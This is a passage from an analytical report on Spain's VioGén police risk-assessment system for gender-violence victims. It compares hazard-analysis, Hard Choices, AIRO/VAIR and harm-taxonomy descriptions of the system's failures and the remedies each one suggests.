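As for dissent, the officer can object to a level that seems too low, and a judge or prosecutor can ask for a new assessment. The woman has more limited options. Police must tell her the level and the main indicators behind it. She can give up protection, a form of exit, if her level is low or medium and no court measures are in force. But her disagreement is not among the protocol's listed reasons for a new assessment, which include a new complaint, a breach of a court order, new information and the passing of time. An officer could treat it as one of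 the "other circumstances" that justify a review, but does not have to.

The ministry mostly expects victims to play down the danger. It warns officers that this is common, and the main aim of the personal safety plan is to correct a woman's perception of her risk. This makes sense for a woman who is excusing her husband, but it is less helpful to one who thinks that "low" is wrong, because the procedure treats the disagreement mainly as her mistake.

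The remedy would be to give the affected women a voice. A woman could have the right to demand a second assessment by a different officer, and survivors could have a say in where the cut-offs are set. Eticas complained in 2022 that nobody had consulted the women the system was meant for.

### In hazard terms

This description is also made here. It takes one loss and follows it down to one decision:

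- **Loss:** A man kills or seriously injures a woman who has reported him.
- **Hazard:** A woman in danger has less police protection than she needs.
- **Unsafe control action:** The officer does not raise a low level when the woman faces a danger that the form missed.

In an invented loss scenario, a woman who speaks little Spanish arrives at a police station at two in the morning, still in shock. The officer marks nine indicators "don't know". If these add nothing to the total, the total comes out low. The officer has never learned what happened to other women whose scores he left at that level, so he has no reason to doubt this one. He sends her home with a list of phone numbers.

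The protocol has some defences against this. Officers are supposed to check other sources and keep the "don't knows" to a minimum, and they have up to 72 hours to correct the form. After that, the next review might be three months away. In Hemid's time the interval for low-risk cases was 60 days, and her husband killed her after about 49 days, so a review held on schedule could have come too late.

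Drawing the control structure also shows that the software's score sets the minimum protection by itself. An officer can raise the assigned level but can't lower it, and the measures attached to each level are compulsory. The officer therefore decides only whether to add protection, although the ministry's position is that police officers make the decisions. The one-way rule prevents one unsafe action, an officer lowering the level, but it can't guarantee that the woman is protected. When a unit can't provide all the required measures, the officer has to tell superiors and record the problem. Meanwhile, the woman may have no police guard at her home even though her assigned level is correct.

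A hazard analyst would then look at the feedback. The developers followed thousands of cases for several months, so Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs Eticas, went too far when she told ABC News that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after scoring. Specialist police units must now add a report to VioGén-2 after every killing or attempted killing, and Ministerio del Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* mentions regular meetings of a board that reviews fatal cases. These reports go to the people who manage the system, but the officer at the station desk also needs them, as would a supervisor who wanted to know which kinds of cases officers most often leave at too low a risk level.

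The likely remedies are changes to the work: an interpreter at the first interview, a second officer to check forms with many gaps, and a phone call in the first week to every woman rated low risk.

### In AIRO and VAIR terms

Golpayegani and colleagues chose VioGén as one of their three test cases, so this description is published. They give the full record as a graph. The table sorts their written account into AIRO's terms, and that sorting is made here:

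| Term | VioGén |
|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement and public services |
| Purpose | Estimating whether the same man will attack a woman again, to decide on her protection |
| Risk source | Ambiguous questions, asked at a bad time |
| Risk | An inaccurate or biased prediction |
| Consequence | Officers leave a wrong score as it is |
| Impact | A woman doesn't get the protection she needs |
| Risk control | Officers can raise the score |

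They consider VioGén likely to be high-risk under the EU's AI Act on two grounds. Police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and it helps to decide who can receive essential public assistance. Both grounds assume that VioGén counts as an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers how to generate its outputs. The ministry could argue that VioGén only calculates its outputs with a fixed formula and uses no machine learning. If a court agreed, the Act's duties would not apply, even though the women it assesses would be in the same danger.

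The published account describes victims answering the questionnaire, but under the protocol officers complete the form. The officer is therefore the AI user, and the woman is an AI subject. If a record reversed these roles, a wrong answer would look like her error.

The terms also help track who is responsible where. *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2025), published in Spain's official gazette (BOE), contains an agreement to bring the Andalusian regional government's units into VioGén-2. A regulator with a record for each deployer could ask whether Andalusia trains its staff as well as the national police do.

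The last entry is the weakest. Golpayegani and colleagues name the officers' power to raise the score as the response to bad data, then add that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. A reader searching such records would learn that VioGén has a risk control, but not that officers rarely use it, unless someone had entered over-reliance as a separate risk with its own control.

It is uncertain how rarely officers change the score. The usual figure, that they keep it in 95 per cent of cases, dates from 2014. That figure alone doesn't prove over-reliance, because officers have no reason to change a correct score and cannot lower one that is too high. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers rely on the software more when they are busy, and their caseload has grown. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports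 101,962 cases under police follow-up in 2024, 22.3 per cent more than the year before.

### In terms of harm

VioGén has an entry in the AIAAIC repository, but the classification below is this report's own. A coder using AIAAIC's taxonomy would record Hemid's death as an actual physical harm, since the press reported it. Under Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, the protection she didn't get could be an allocative harm. Her death would probably come under "diminished health and well-being", though that heading doesn't fit a murder well.

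Neither label establishes what VioGén contributed to the woman's death. The software produced the risk score, an officer accepted it, a court or the police released her husband, and he killed her. A higher score might have saved her, or he might have found and killed her anyway.

Harm categories are more useful when applied to many cases. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues claim on a conference poster that five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women were killed by a partner they or others had already reported. They use this to dispute the idea that foreign-born women suffer fewer repeat attacks after a first complaint. If VioGén misses more of the danger to foreign-born women than to Spanish-born women, that is a quality-of-service harm, and possibly discrimination in AIAAIC's terms.

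A poster is weak evidence, and the score is only one possible explanation. Foreign-born women may face more dangerous men, have more trouble making themselves understood at the police station, or get a slower response when they call. But a category for unequal service would at least prompt someone to calculate error rates by country of birth, which an analyst tracing a single death might not think to do.

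The categories can also cover harm to the accused man. Under the protocol, he is an "aggressor" as soon as police identify him as initially responsible, before any trial. In some serious cases, officers may tell a woman that his data are already in VioGén because of an earlier complaint by somebody else. The ministry excludes complaints that ended in acquittal or full dismissal, but a man with an unresolved false complaint against him could still lose his privacy or reputation. The loss and hazard chosen above do not cover this harm.

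### The five descriptions compared

| Vocabulary | Origin of the description | What it brings out | What it hides | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Published | How the total becomes a level, and how little anyone outside knows about its errors | What officers and women do with the level | New weights and a fresh validation study |
| Hard Choices | Made here | That cut-offs ration protection, and that the woman has little voice | Why a particular officer misses a particular danger | A right to a second assessment, and survivors' involvement in setting cut-offs |
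| Hazard | Made here | Gaps in the form, late reviews and missing feedback | Whether the ministry has chosen the right losses | Interpreters, second checks and early phone calls |
| AIRO and VAIR | Published, with the terms sorted here | Roles, legal category and listed controls | Whether a listed control works | A complete record for each deployer |
| Harm | Made here | Who suffers, including groups and wrongly accused men | What the software contributed | Error rates by group, and redress |

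Some of these remedies can easily be combined. New weights don't prevent the use of an interpreter, and a regulator could keep records of both.

### A second interview for whom?

The hazard and Hard Choices descriptions both support giving some low-rated women a second interview, but not the same women. Suppose a police unit has 1,000 women at the low level and time for 50 longer interviews this month. A hazard analyst would look for cases where the form has probably missed something, such as those with the most "don't know" answers. A reader of the Hard Choices lexicon would offer the interviews to women who dispute their level.

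One of the 1,000 women insists that her husband is harmless, and the officer has left a third of her form blank. Only the first method finds her, because she would never ask for a review. Another woman has a complete form and a low total, but she is certain that her former partner will come back. She can't point to a new threat that would satisfy the officer, so only the second method gets her an interview.

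The second woman's fear also belongs in a hazard analysis, as feedback. The earlier form already included the indicator "the victim thinks that the aggressor may kill her". But once her fear is an input, the software can outweigh it with other inputs, which leaves her no better off. The Hard Choices remedy differs because somebody has to answer her even when the total score is low.

The unit could give each method 25 interviews and record how many women in each group turned out to need more protection. If the group chosen for gaps in their forms included far more of these women, the unit would have good reason to give that method more of the interviews, but not to stop answering the women who ask.
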